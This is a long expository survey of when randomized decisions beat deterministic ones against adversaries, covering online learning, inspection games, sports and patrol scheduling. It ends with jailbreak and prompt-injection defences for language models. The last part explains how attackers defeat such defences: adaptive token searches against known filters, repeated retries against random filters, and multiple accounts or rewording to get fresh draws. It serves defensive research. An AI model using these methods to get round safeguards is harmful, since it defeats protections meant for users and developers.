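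- The learner accepts at least 100 times in every phase. It has then made at least 1,000 mistakes, and expert 11 may have been right throughout.
- In some phase, say phase 4, the learner accepts fewer than 100 times. The adversary declares every apple that the learner rejected in that phase to have been good. The learner was then wrong in all 1,000 rounds of the phase, while expert 4 was wrong fewer than 100 times in the whole game.

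Either way, the learner makes at least $T^{3/4} = 1{,}000$ mistakes. The adversary can force this many because it knows in advance which apples the learner won't taste. If the learner tastes at random moments, the adversary can't put the good apples only where they will go untasted. With $n$ experts, a randomized learner makes at most $k + O(\sqrt{T\log n})$ mistakes.

Filmus and colleagues found a similar effect when there are $k$ possible labels and the learner sees only whether its answer was right. The gap between deterministic and randomized learners can then be of order $k$, but no larger than order $k\log k$. When the learner sees the correct label, the gap is at most a factor of 2.

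### Thresholds in an unknown order

In other problems the learner can ask for information, but each request counts against it. *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) studies $T$ known items that have a hidden order. All items up to a hidden cutoff in that order have label 1, and the others have label 0. The learner predicts the labels one by one and may consult an *oracle*, a program that has access to the order but not the cutoff. The learner can submit any set of labelled items, and the oracle returns a labelling of all $T$ items that fits both the set and the hidden order, or reports that none exists.

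Several labellings usually fit, so the oracle needs a rule for choosing among them. Li first considers the rule that returns the labelling with the fewest 1s. For every deterministic learner, there is an order and a cutoff for which the number of mistakes plus the number of oracle calls is at least $T-1$. With 1,000 items, a deterministic learner that makes at most ten mistakes therefore needs at least 989 calls in the worst case. Under the same rule, a randomized learner by Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami makes only on the order of $\log T$ mistakes and $\log T$ calls on average.

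The adversary in Li's proof keeps a block of items whose order it has not yet fixed. If the learner asks for a labelling in which item 7 has label 1, the adversary puts item 7 at the front of the block, so the learner learns nothing about the other items from the answer. If the learner asks for items 7 and 12 to have label 1, the adversary puts item 12 at the end of the block. The answer then gives label 1 to the whole block, whatever the order of the other items. Each call fixes the position of at most one item, and any prediction about an item whose position is not yet fixed can turn out wrong.

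A random question is harder to neutralize. If the learner picks an item at random after the order is fixed and asks for it to have label 1, the oracle returns everything up to that item. This cuts the order at a random place, and a few such cuts usually make the uncertain part much shorter.

The oracle can also make randomness unnecessary. If it always returns the labelling whose cutoff is in the middle of those still possible, a deterministic learner needs only about $\log_2T$ calls and makes about as many mistakes, or ten of each for 1,000 items. But if the oracle instead returns the possible labelling whose cutoff is closest to a fixed point in the middle of the whole order, the deterministic learner's calls and mistakes combined again grow in proportion to $T$. Randomness therefore helps here only if the oracle's choices are unhelpful. It also stops helping if the oracle only reports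 whether a suitable labelling exists, because deterministic and randomized learners then both need on the order of $T$ calls to keep mistakes to order $\log T$.

Random questions can't eliminate all mistakes. Li proves that, on a hard distribution of orders and cutoffs, a learner who averages one call for a million items makes at least about 3,900 mistakes on average.

### People who adjust to the classifier

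When a bank publishes its loan criteria, applicants will open or close credit cards to meet them. In *strategic classification*, a graph describes such changes. Each node is a possible set of features, and a line joins two nodes if an applicant can move from one to the other. $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. An applicant whom the bank would reject moves to a neighbouring node that the bank accepts, if there is one. The bank sees an applicant's features only after the move.

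Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, use a star graph, which has a centre and $\Delta$ leaves. Each hypothesis accepts a single leaf, and one hypothesis is perfect. An applicant at the centre can move to any leaf, while an applicant at a leaf can move only to the centre. Whatever deterministic classifier the bank publishes, the adversary has a suitable applicant:

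- If the bank accepts the centre, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant from a leaf, who moves to the centre and gets the loan.
- If the bank accepts nobody, the adversary sends a qualified applicant who starts at the centre.
- If the bank accepts some leaves but not the centre, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant from one of those leaves.

Each mistake rules out at most one hypothesis, so the bank makes at least $\Delta-1$ mistakes. With 100 leaves, that is 99.

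Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, show that a randomized bank makes at most $\log\Delta$ mistakes on the same graph. The bank picks one of the $k$ remaining hypotheses uniformly at random and publishes it. A qualified applicant at the centre moves to the accepted leaf, so there is no mistake. An unqualified applicant at a leaf gets the loan with probability $1/k$, and the bank can rule out that leaf whichever hypothesis it drew. A qualified applicant at the right leaf probably gets rejected, but this happens only once because it reveals the perfect hypothesis. The worst expected total is $1/\Delta+\dots+1/3+1/2$, or 4.2 mistakes for 100 leaves.

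This result depends on applicants seeing the draw before they move. Suppose they see only the probabilities and the bank draws afterwards. With 100 equally likely leaves, a qualified applicant at the centre has to pick a leaf blindly and gets rejected 99% of the time. When moving to a neighbour is free, the bank errs at least half the time whatever probabilities it chooses. If every node has less than a 50% chance of acceptance, the adversary sends a qualified applicant from the centre. If some node has at least a 50% chance, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who is at that node or can reach it. The best hypothesis errs in at most $T/\Delta$ rounds, so regret is linear in $T$. Over 10,000 rounds with 100 leaves, the bank makes at least 5,000 expected mistakes and the best hypothesis makes at most 100.

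The bank can publish the draw because the adversary must still choose the next applicant before the draw happens. The applicant's interests differ from the adversary's. The applicant wants a loan, and the bank wants to give one if the applicant is qualified. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang describe this as the bank colluding with the applicants against the adversary. Their algorithms for the case without a perfect hypothesis also accept everybody in a few randomly chosen rounds. Nobody has a reason to change their features in those rounds, so the bank sees the true ones.

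The advantage on the star graph doesn't extend to every graph. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, proved the first lower bound for randomized learners in this problem when some hypothesis is perfect. In games longer than about $L\Delta^2$ rounds, there are graphs and classes on which every learner makes on the order of $L\Delta$ mistakes, which is also the known lower bound for deterministic learners. With $L=1$ and $\Delta=100$, that threshold is about 10,000 rounds. In shorter games, their randomized algorithm makes on the order of $\sqrt{TL\log\Delta}$ mistakes, which improves on the best known deterministic guarantee.

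If no hypothesis is perfect, randomization again has a clear advantage. The star graph then forces a deterministic bank to err in every round, while the randomized algorithm of Hutton and colleagues achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ with $N$ hypotheses, the same rate as without strategic behaviour. Their algorithm uses classifiers from outside the class, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve that rate without doing so.

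### When one decision can replace the draw

A deterministic decision-maker can copy a randomized rule if two conditions hold. One is that a single decision can stand in for the draw. Suppose that for any probabilities $p$ that the rule may use, there is a permitted decision $x$ with

$$\ell(x,z)\ \le\ C\sum_a p(a)\,\ell(a,z)\qquad\text{for every move } z \text{ of the adversary}$$

The total loss from playing $x$ in every round is then at most $C$ times the expected loss of the randomized rule. If the losses are convex, $x$ is the average of the randomized rule's actions and $C=1$, so the deterministic rule's loss is no larger. If the learner may predict any label, $x$ is the label the randomized rule is most likely to predict and $C=2$. This factor of 2 is harmless if the randomized rule makes few mistakes, but it allows linear regret if even the best hypothesis errs in a constant fraction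 of rounds.

For a proper learner with $n$ singletons, $C$ must be at least $n$. Each fixed singleton has a loss of 1 on the item it labels 1 when that item's true label is 0, while a uniformly drawn singleton has an expected loss of at most $1/n$ on any item with true label 0. Similarly, on the star graph, each fixed classifier misjudges some applicant whom the random classifier misjudges with probability at most $1/k$.

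The other condition is that the decision-maker can compute the probabilities $p$ without making the draws. It can do this if its actions don't affect the evidence, as when it always sees the correct label. In apple tasting, the evidence depends on which items the learner accepts, and in Li's problem it depends on the questions. A deterministic rule then fixes in advance where the learner will look given each possible record, so an adversary who knows the rule can put the informative cases elsewhere.

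## Experiments and field records: people and agencies facing opponents who watch them

The theorems assume that the adversary knows the decision-maker's rule and responds to it perfectly, and that the decision-maker can draw at random. Real opponents may be slow to notice a pattern, and people who try to be unpredictable may create patterns without meaning to. Researchers have looked for both failings in laboratory games about theft and in the records of professional sport. Some US security agencies avoid the second failing by having software draw their patrol schedules at random.

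### The inspection game

Suppose a person can break a rule, and an inspector can check at some cost whether this has happened. A violation brings a gain of $g$ if nobody checks and a penalty of $F$ if somebody does. If the audit probability (the chance of a check) is $q$, a violation is worth on average

$$(1-q)\,g-qF$$

This is zero when $q=g/(g+F)$, which is 10% for $g=1$ and $F=9$. Violations are profitable only if the inspector checks less often than that.

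In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), each check costs the inspector $k$, and each violation found earns the inspector a larger reward $r$. If people violate with probability $v$, the inspector earns $vr-k$ per check on average, which is zero when $v=k/r$.

No pair of deterministic choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the other player never violates, so the inspector would do better to stop checking and save the cost. But violating then becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, both must randomize. The inspector checks with probability $g/(g+F)$, and the other player violates with probability $k/r$.

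Oddly, the penalty doesn't appear in $k/r$. Raising $F$ from 9 to 99 lowers the audit probability from 10% to 1% but leaves violations just as common. A higher penalty deters people at first, but inspectors then find fewer violations and cut back until breaking the rule is worthwhile again. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this as a challenge to the whole policy of deterrence. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same trade-off when one AI model audits another.

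The paradox depends on an inspector who checks only when it gains from checking. An agency that can commit to an audit probability of 11% deters violations, because each violation then has an expected payoff of −0.1 when $g=1$ and $F=9$, but the agency must keep paying for audits that find nothing. A higher penalty helps this agency, because with $F=99$ an audit probability of 1.1% deters just as well.

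The checks must also be hard to predict. Inspecting every tenth item gives the right frequency, but someone who notices the pattern can break the rule on the other nine items and gain 9 without being penalized. If the inspector instead checks each item independently with a probability of 10%, the same nine violations gain nothing on average.

### Theft and inspection in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction about penalties on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them became inspectors, and the other half could steal from each other. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors, one for each thief. Each theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. A check cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft, so the equilibrium theft rate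 was 50%.

A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a fine of either 6 or 25, so the net penalty $F$ was either 1 or 20. The equilibrium inspection rates are therefore 5/6, or 83%, with the low fine and 5/25, or 20%, with the high one. One group of participants played 15 rounds with the low fine and then 15 with the high one, and the other group did the reverse. The table gives the range containing the middle half of the 15 round averages.

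| | Equilibrium | Low fine first | High fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors checked less when the fine was high, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. The thieves also stole less, although in theory the fine should not affect theft. In *Crime and Punishment*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimates that the high fine lowered inspection by 15 percentage points and theft by 21, compared with predicted changes of 63 and 0.

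Both sides reacted to their opponents in the right direction, but far more weakly than the adversary in the theorems would. With the low fine and an inspection rate of 55%, a theft earned 1.7 points on average, yet people declined to steal about a third of the time. With the high fine and an inspection rate of 40%, a theft lost 5 points on average, yet people stole in about four rounds out of ten. Inspectors could have earned 1.5 points per check when 65% of people were stealing, but they checked only a little more than half the time.

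To explain this, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who respond to the average of their own past experience, which is in effect follow-the-leader. The simulated rates of theft and inspection rose and fell, but their averages matched the equilibrium. When random noise had about half the weight in each decision, the rates resembled those of the human players. This kind of noise pulls both rates towards 50% whatever the payoffs are, and Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of noise they chose. I think the match describes how weakly people respond, but it isn't strong evidence about how they make decisions.

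Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in this game. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied the inspectors' incentives instead of the fine in an experiment with 200 people. In theory, stronger incentives to inspect should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspection rose too. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', whereas in equilibrium their behavior would depend only on their opponents' payoffs.

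Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, had 675 online participants play a related game once. One player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the size of the fine but not the chance of detection. A monitor, who also knew the fine, chose that chance from five levels between 25% and 85%, at a cost that rose from 75 to 750 points. When a computer drew the fine at random, the monitors' choices had no clear relation to it. When a person had chosen the fine, monitors tended to choose a higher chance of detection when the fine was higher, the opposite of the inspection game's prediction. Thefts were also less common when fines were higher.

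The monitors earned no money for catching anyone, so this isn't a clean test of the equilibrium. A monitor who cared only about money would have picked 25% every time. The results on beliefs are more informative. Potential thieves guessed the chance of detection for each possible fine, and their average guess barely changed with the fine. Depending on the version of the game, between 28% and 42% of them guessed the monitor's actual choice. Opponents who have never seen an inspector at work may therefore know very little about the audit probability, and an agency that relies on deterrence would have to make it known.

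In the Leipzig experiment, new groups formed every round, so nobody could study one opponent's habits. The experiment tested whether people got the overall rates of their choices right. It is easier to study in sport whether people can keep the order of their choices unpredictable to someone who has watched them for hours.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in soccer is close to matching pennies. The kicker and the goalkeeper must each pick a side at about the same time, and the goalkeeper wants the choices to match. If both play the equilibrium, a kicker should score equally often with every option he uses, since otherwise he could gain by using the best one more. His choices should also be independent, so that past kicks don't help the goalkeeper.

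In 2002, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose studied all 459 penalty kicks from three years of the top French and Italian leagues. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) explain in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that most kickers take few penalties and rarely face the same goalkeeper twice, so the data provide little information about any one player. Chiappori and colleagues therefore looked for predictions that still hold when the data for all players are pooled. One is that kickers should aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there, and they did. Only 27 kickers had taken five or more kicks. A test at the 10% level rejected equal success rates for five of them, compared with the 2.7 rejections expected by chance. Coloma (2007), in *Penalty Kicks in Soccer*, analysed the same kicks with a different statistical method and got similar results.

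Palacios-Huerta's 2003 study had more kicks per player. It covered 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 each. A test at the 5% level rejected equal success rates to the left and right for two of the kickers, where chance would produce about one. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices were independent from one kick to the next. Gauriot and colleagues object that this analysis treats all the goalkeepers a kicker faces as one person. A kicker should mix his shots differently against different goalkeepers, so pooling them could hide a departure from the equilibrium or create a false one.

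If professionals do randomize well, the skill may not carry over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players also followed the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate this in 2010, and in the same year Wooders argued that even the original data were inconsistent with equilibrium play.

### Tennis serves

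Tennis provides many more choices by the same two people. The server aims at the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to lean one way before seeing where the ball will go. Suppose a serve to the left wins 58% of points if the receiver leans left and 79% otherwise, while a serve to the right wins 49% if the receiver leans right and 73% otherwise. If the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points with either serve. The server's success rates therefore show whether the *receiver* is mixing correctly. To judge whether the server is unpredictable, we have to look at the order of the serves.

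Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied ten long matches between top men, most of them finals of major tournaments. They divided each match into four situations, according to who was serving and from which side of the court, giving 40 situations and about 3,000 serves. A test at the 5% level rejected equal win rates for left and right serves in only one of the 40 situations, when chance would produce two rejections. The exception was Pete Sampras in the 1995 US Open final, who from one side of the court won 61% of points when he served to the left and 85% when he served to the right.

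However, the test can miss large differences because there are so few serves per situation. At Wimbledon in 1974, Stan Smith, serving from one side of the court, won 62% of 53 serves to the left and 48% of 29 serves to the right, a gap that could easily have been luck.

The order of the serves fitted the theory less well. Even these players switched sides too often, as people usually do in psychology experiments when they try to act randomly. A receiver who knows this can expect the server to switch sides more often than he would predict based on the server's overall proportions alone. Walker and Wooders found much larger departures from randomness when they applied the same tests to data from a laboratory game.

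Gauriot and colleagues repeated the study with ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, men won 65.0% of points when serving left and 64.7% when serving right. For women, the figures were 57.9% and 56.6%. The formal test compares win rates within each match, so opposite errors by different players can't cancel out. It showed no sign of a difference for men.

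The result for women was borderline. The test has a random component, and when it was repeated 10,000 times on the same first serves, it rejected equal win rates about 45% of the time. The departures from equality came from matches where the receiver ranked in the lower half, while matches with better receivers were consistent with the theory. The same test rejected equality in every repetition on data from a 1987 laboratory experiment, in which 25 pairs of people played a simple card game 105 times.

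With this much data, the patterns in the order of serves were clear for both sexes, but stronger for women than for men. Among men, they were weaker for higher-ranked players. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more to lose by being predictable, because 8.7% of their first serves are aces (serves that the receiver doesn't touch), compared with 4.4% for women.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute the finding of equal win rates. They include serves aimed at the receiver's body, and they let the chance of success depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves. A server may be more accurate when repeating a serve, for example, or the receiver may return it better. With these changes, they reject equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic.

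Anderson and colleagues calculate that with the best sequence of serves, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. These gains are large partly because a game takes at least four points, so small advantages add up. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the missed gains to servers' mistaken beliefs about which serves work best.

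I'd treat the exact numbers with caution. The model has 324 combinations of score and recent serves, too many to estimate separately from the available data, so the results depend on a simplified version with 44 parameters. Picking the best strategy from uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate its value. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the estimates at random, and the best strategies still did much better.

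More importantly, the calculation assumes that the receiver doesn't react. Anderson and colleagues advise against these strategies because they are deterministic and a receiver would eventually learn them. They also calculate randomized strategies that allow for errors in the estimates. These still raise the server's chances significantly and are harder for the receiver to detect.

The re-analysis also makes the evidence on predictability harder to interpret. If repeating a serve changes its chance of success, the best strategy depends on the previous serve, so the order of serves can show some pattern even in equilibrium. Such a pattern is a mistake only if the opponent could exploit it.

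Even so, people seem able to come close to the right proportions after years of practice against opponents who punish errors, though they still find it hard to make each choice independent of the last. Their opponents are imperfect too, since servers would probably have lost their habits if receivers had taken full advantage of every one. Results from other sports are mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite strong evidence against equilibrium play in baseball pitching and American football. The "mind reading machines" at Bell Labs suggest that software may find patterns that human opponents miss.

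### Patrol schedules drawn by software

A security agency can avoid the habit of switching too often by letting a computer make the random draws. The usual model is a *Stackelberg security game*, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker observes the probabilities, but not the draw itself, before choosing a target.

For example, suppose an airport has one patrol for two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal does 3 units of damage at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and does 1 unit of damage. If the patrol guards A with probability 75% and B otherwise, the expected damage is 0.75 at either terminal, which is the lowest the defender can guarantee. As with the inspector's checks, a fixed cycle with the same proportions would not work, because an attacker who worked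 it out could strike A when the patrol was at B.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists three US deployments of such software: Los Angeles International Airport, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard. At the airport, the software randomized vehicle checkpoints on the access roads and dog patrols in the terminals. It also chose which passenger flights armed air marshals would travel on and planned the Coast Guard's boat patrols in ports. Schedules must also respect limits such as working hours and travel times, so the software can't draw each location independently.

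Kim and colleagues report that these systems have saved the US government more than $100 million. Their co-author Milind Tambe is a leading researcher on the systems, so the assessment isn't disinterested. Saving money also doesn't show that attacks fell, because an agency could save money with software that assigns staff more efficiently, even if no attacker ever studied the schedule.

Attacks are too rare to show whether random patrols work. Suppose an airport faces one attempt every 20 years on average, and random patrols cut that rate in half. The chance of a decade without an attempt then rises from 61% to 78%, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the patrols work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, an analyst would need more than 900 years of airport records with the software and as many without it, such as ten years of records from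 over 90 airports in each group.

Even a clear fall in attacks would be hard to interpret without a control group of similar airports that kept their old schedules. An airport that buys scheduling software may also hire more guards or install better cameras, and threats change for reasons unrelated to patrols. Attackers who give up on one airport may choose another, which would improve the first airport's records without making the country as a whole safer.

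The assumption that attackers know the patrol probabilities is equally hard to check, because attackers who are deterred leave no record of having watched. In their auditing proposals, Kim and colleagues defend a similar assumption as a precaution, arguing that a policy that works when part of it leaks should also work against opponents who know less. This is a reasonable argument for randomizing when doing so adds little burden, but an agency can't use it to estimate how much it would lose by keeping a fixed schedule, because that depends on how closely its actual opponents are watching.

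## Attack tests on deterministic and random defences of language models

Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether random patrols work, but researchers can stage thousands of attacks on a language model at little cost. In a "jailbreak", a user tries to get harmful help that the developer trained the model to refuse, while in a "prompt injection", an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. *SoK* (2026) surveys defences such as filters that screen each input before it reaches the model and safety instructions that the developer adds to the prompt.

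An attacker needs to find only one harmful input that passes a deterministic defence, because the same input will pass again. An attacker with a copy of the defence can search for such an input in private. Without a copy, the attacker can send inputs to the live system and see which get through.

### When the attacker has the defence

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports automated searches of this kind on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. The attacker could add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each request. Robustness was the share of requests the model still refused, according to a program that looks for typical refusal phrases.

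The table shows results for one model, Llama-3-8B. In the first column, the search had access only to the undefended model, and in the second it also had full access to the defence.

| Defence | Robustness, defence unknown | Robustness, defence known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 98% | 0% |
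| Automatically tuned safety prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM (random changes to characters) | – | 64% |

Across all three models, the deterministic defences kept 0–2% robustness against an attacker with access to them, while the random ones kept 62–88%. The deterministic defences behaved like the bit predictors in Cover's argument, which perform acceptably on most sequences but get every bit wrong on a sequence built to defeat them.

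### Randomness can hide a weakness

Chen and colleagues warn against treating the random defences' scores as confirmation of the theory, although they seem to support it. An automated search improves an attack by comparing the results of similar inputs, and random changes make those results harder to compare. Against the random defences, their search did not converge reliably even in 1,000 steps. The 62–88% is therefore only an upper limit on robustness, and a better search might lower it considerably.

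Chen and colleagues expect this because twenty extra tokens are enough to change what a request means, so a safety detector should not be able to give the same verdict whatever those tokens are. Random masking also scored higher than SmoothLLM on every model, which they attribute to masking being more random and therefore harder to test, rather than to its being safer.

Random defences also did badly against some attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. When the attacker used long, natural-looking prompts, Vicuna-7B refused 66% of the requests with no defence, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement.

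The same thing happened earlier in image recognition. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven mainly made attacks harder to search for. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by targeting the defence's average behaviour. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted only attacks that worked ten times out of ten. They add that increasing the time needed to break a defence from one second to ten does not make it more robust.

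An image that succeeds in ten out of ten attempts shows how this differs from matching pennies. Suppose a defender picks one of two filters at random for each request. If each filter stops every harmful input that passes the other, randomizing helps because no harmful input gets through more than half the time. But if an input passes both filters, it always gets through, however the defender chooses between them.

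Overconfidence in new defences is still common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences of language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### What a certificate guarantees

Failed attacks can't prove that a defence is safe, so Chen and colleagues also calculated certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter how a detector classifies a given input.

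Randomized smoothing comes from image recognition. The defender makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and picks the most common label. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise doesn't work for text, because a token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Methods for text therefore mask or replace whole tokens.

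Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the detector flags the text $z$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. The smoothed detector uses the probability that a random noisy copy of the input $x$ gets flagged:

$$g(x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,f(z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the noise turns $x$ into $z$. Each noisy copy is random, but $g(x)$ is a fixed number for each $x$, just as Hedge's probabilities are fixed once the past losses are known. A detector that blocks $x$ when $g(x)\ge\tau$, for some threshold $\tau$, is therefore deterministic, and an attacker who has the detector can look for an input with a low $g$. Averaging provides the protection by limiting how far a small change in the input can move $g$.

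The limit is easy to derive for masking. Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability $\beta$, and the attacker changes $d$ tokens of $x$ to get $x'$. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise masks all the changed positions, and nothing in the noisy copy shows whether it came from $x$ or $x'$. At worst, the detector misses every other copy of $x'$, so

$$g(x')\ \ge\ g(x)-(1-\beta^d)$$

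This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of changes grows. If $\beta=0.1$ and the detector flags every noisy copy of the original, $g$ is at least 0.1 after one change, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. To get any useful certificates, Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.000046, which means blocking an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. When they recalculated some of their results with $\tau=0.1$, the average certified number of changes fell to zero.

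With the low threshold, a detector based on GPT-4o and random token replacement was certified against an average of 2.02 token changes. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 in a narrower setting. In that setting, the first ten tokens of the request stay fixed, and the attacker can replace only the later tokens and any padding added after the request. Neither certificate covers inserted or deleted tokens.

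These results don't confirm the 62–88%, because they concern a detector's verdict instead of a model's refusals and cover far fewer changes than the 20 tokens in the attack tests. But a much larger certificate would make little sense for such short requests, since Chen and colleagues estimate that removing the information in about three tokens is enough to make the average request harmless.

Using the certificate also takes a lot of computation. If $g(x)$ is exactly at the threshold, a sample of 100,000 noisy copies has a 99% chance of containing at least one flagged copy, while a sample of ten has a chance of about 0.05%. The defender also needs to know how often such a sensitive detector blocks harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that it produced no false alarms on a set of harmless prompts, but didn't check it on a separate set.

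SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once the noise changes at least $k$ of its characters. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured attacks on two models and found that the success rate falls gradually as noise increases and doesn't reach zero. They assume instead that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. In their example, $k$ is 6, $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the defender takes a vote over ten noisy copies. The attack then has about a 93% chance of failing on each copy, and the formula implies that it wins the vote less than once in 20,000 attempts.

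But $\varepsilon$ comes from tests of known attacks. If someone finds an attack that works on 70% of noisy copies, the same vote lets it through about 85% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever result is more likely on a single copy, whether or not that result is safe.

### The arithmetic of retries

A defence that makes a fresh draw for every request also gives the attacker another chance with the same input. If a filter stops each attempt independently with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is

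$$1-0.95^{50}\approx0.92$$

To bring this below 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of single attempts.

The same filter looks very different when measured by regret. If each pass counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss over 50 rounds is 2.5, or 0.05 per round, whereas a deterministic filter with a known weakness loses 1 every round. This is the right comparison for spam, where 50 messages do about 50 times as much harm as one. But if a single pass reveals a password, the defender cares more about the chance of any success than about the average loss.

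*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The paper compares randomized smoothing for images with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. When an attacker submitted the same image repeatedly, the accuracy of the random version kept falling, while the fixed version gave the same answer each time.

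When a defence reuses its noise, the certificate no longer holds against an attacker who knows that noise. In the tests, however, this knowledge hardly helped the attacker once the defence averaged at least five noisy copies. Another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second model, had an accuracy under attack of 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise removal, not from unpredictability, and they advise designers to avoid randomness where possible. The drop of 21 points with one fixed pattern is still substantial. It could mean that fresh noise made the defence safer or only that it made attacks harder to find. Athalye and colleagues had warned about this ambiguity.

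Language models are often somewhat random themselves, because they draw each word from a probability distribution. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured repeated prompt injections against a small open model and found the attempts close to independent. The most effective type of attack succeeded in about 50% of single attempts. The chance of at least one success was 86% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten, compared with 87.5% and 99.9% for fully independent attempts. A safety instruction in the prompt lowered the success rate for single attempts to 46%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was still 99.4%. Each single-attempt estimate comes from only 24 samples, so the difference between 50% and 46% may be due to chance.

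An attacker can also vary the input, which makes retries useful against deterministic defences too. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested defences that include "sanitisers", which clean suspicious text before the model reads it. One sanitiser reduced attack success by 22% against a single type of attack text, but by only 3% when the attacker could choose the best of 34 types for each question. Another sanitiser's reduction fell only from 43% to 38%. An average over single attempts therefore can't show how well a defence will withstand a persistent attacker.

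### Making retries less useful

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. With three attempts, the chance of passing the 95% filter is 14% instead of 92%. The limit has to apply to the attacker, not just to each account, because someone with 20 accounts gets 60 attempts and a 95% chance. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses services that track users' earlier requests and similarly concludes that retries remove a defence's advantage unless the service can link the attempts or make them costly.

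Penalties can deter attempts, as fines do in the inspection game. For example, a service could close an account after its first blocked request. An attacker with no other account then has only a 5% chance of getting a harmful request through. But the rule would also penalize honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing the account.

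A service can also use the same draw whenever it receives the same input, for example by calculating the random numbers from the input and a secret key. Suppose an attacker sends one input 1,000 times, and each draw lets it through with a probability of 5%:

| | Chance of at least one pass | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw each time | almost 100% | 50 |
| Same draw for the same input | 5% | 50 |

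Reusing the same draw for a repeated input doesn't change the average success rate, so it doesn't help against spam, but it greatly reduces the chance of a first success. It also makes the worst case worse, because an input that passes once will pass all 1,000 times. The protection covers only exact repetition. If a slight rewording brings a new draw, the attacker again has 50 independent attempts and a 92% chance of at least one success, so the service has to treat near-copies as the same input.

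### Random and changing defences in 2026

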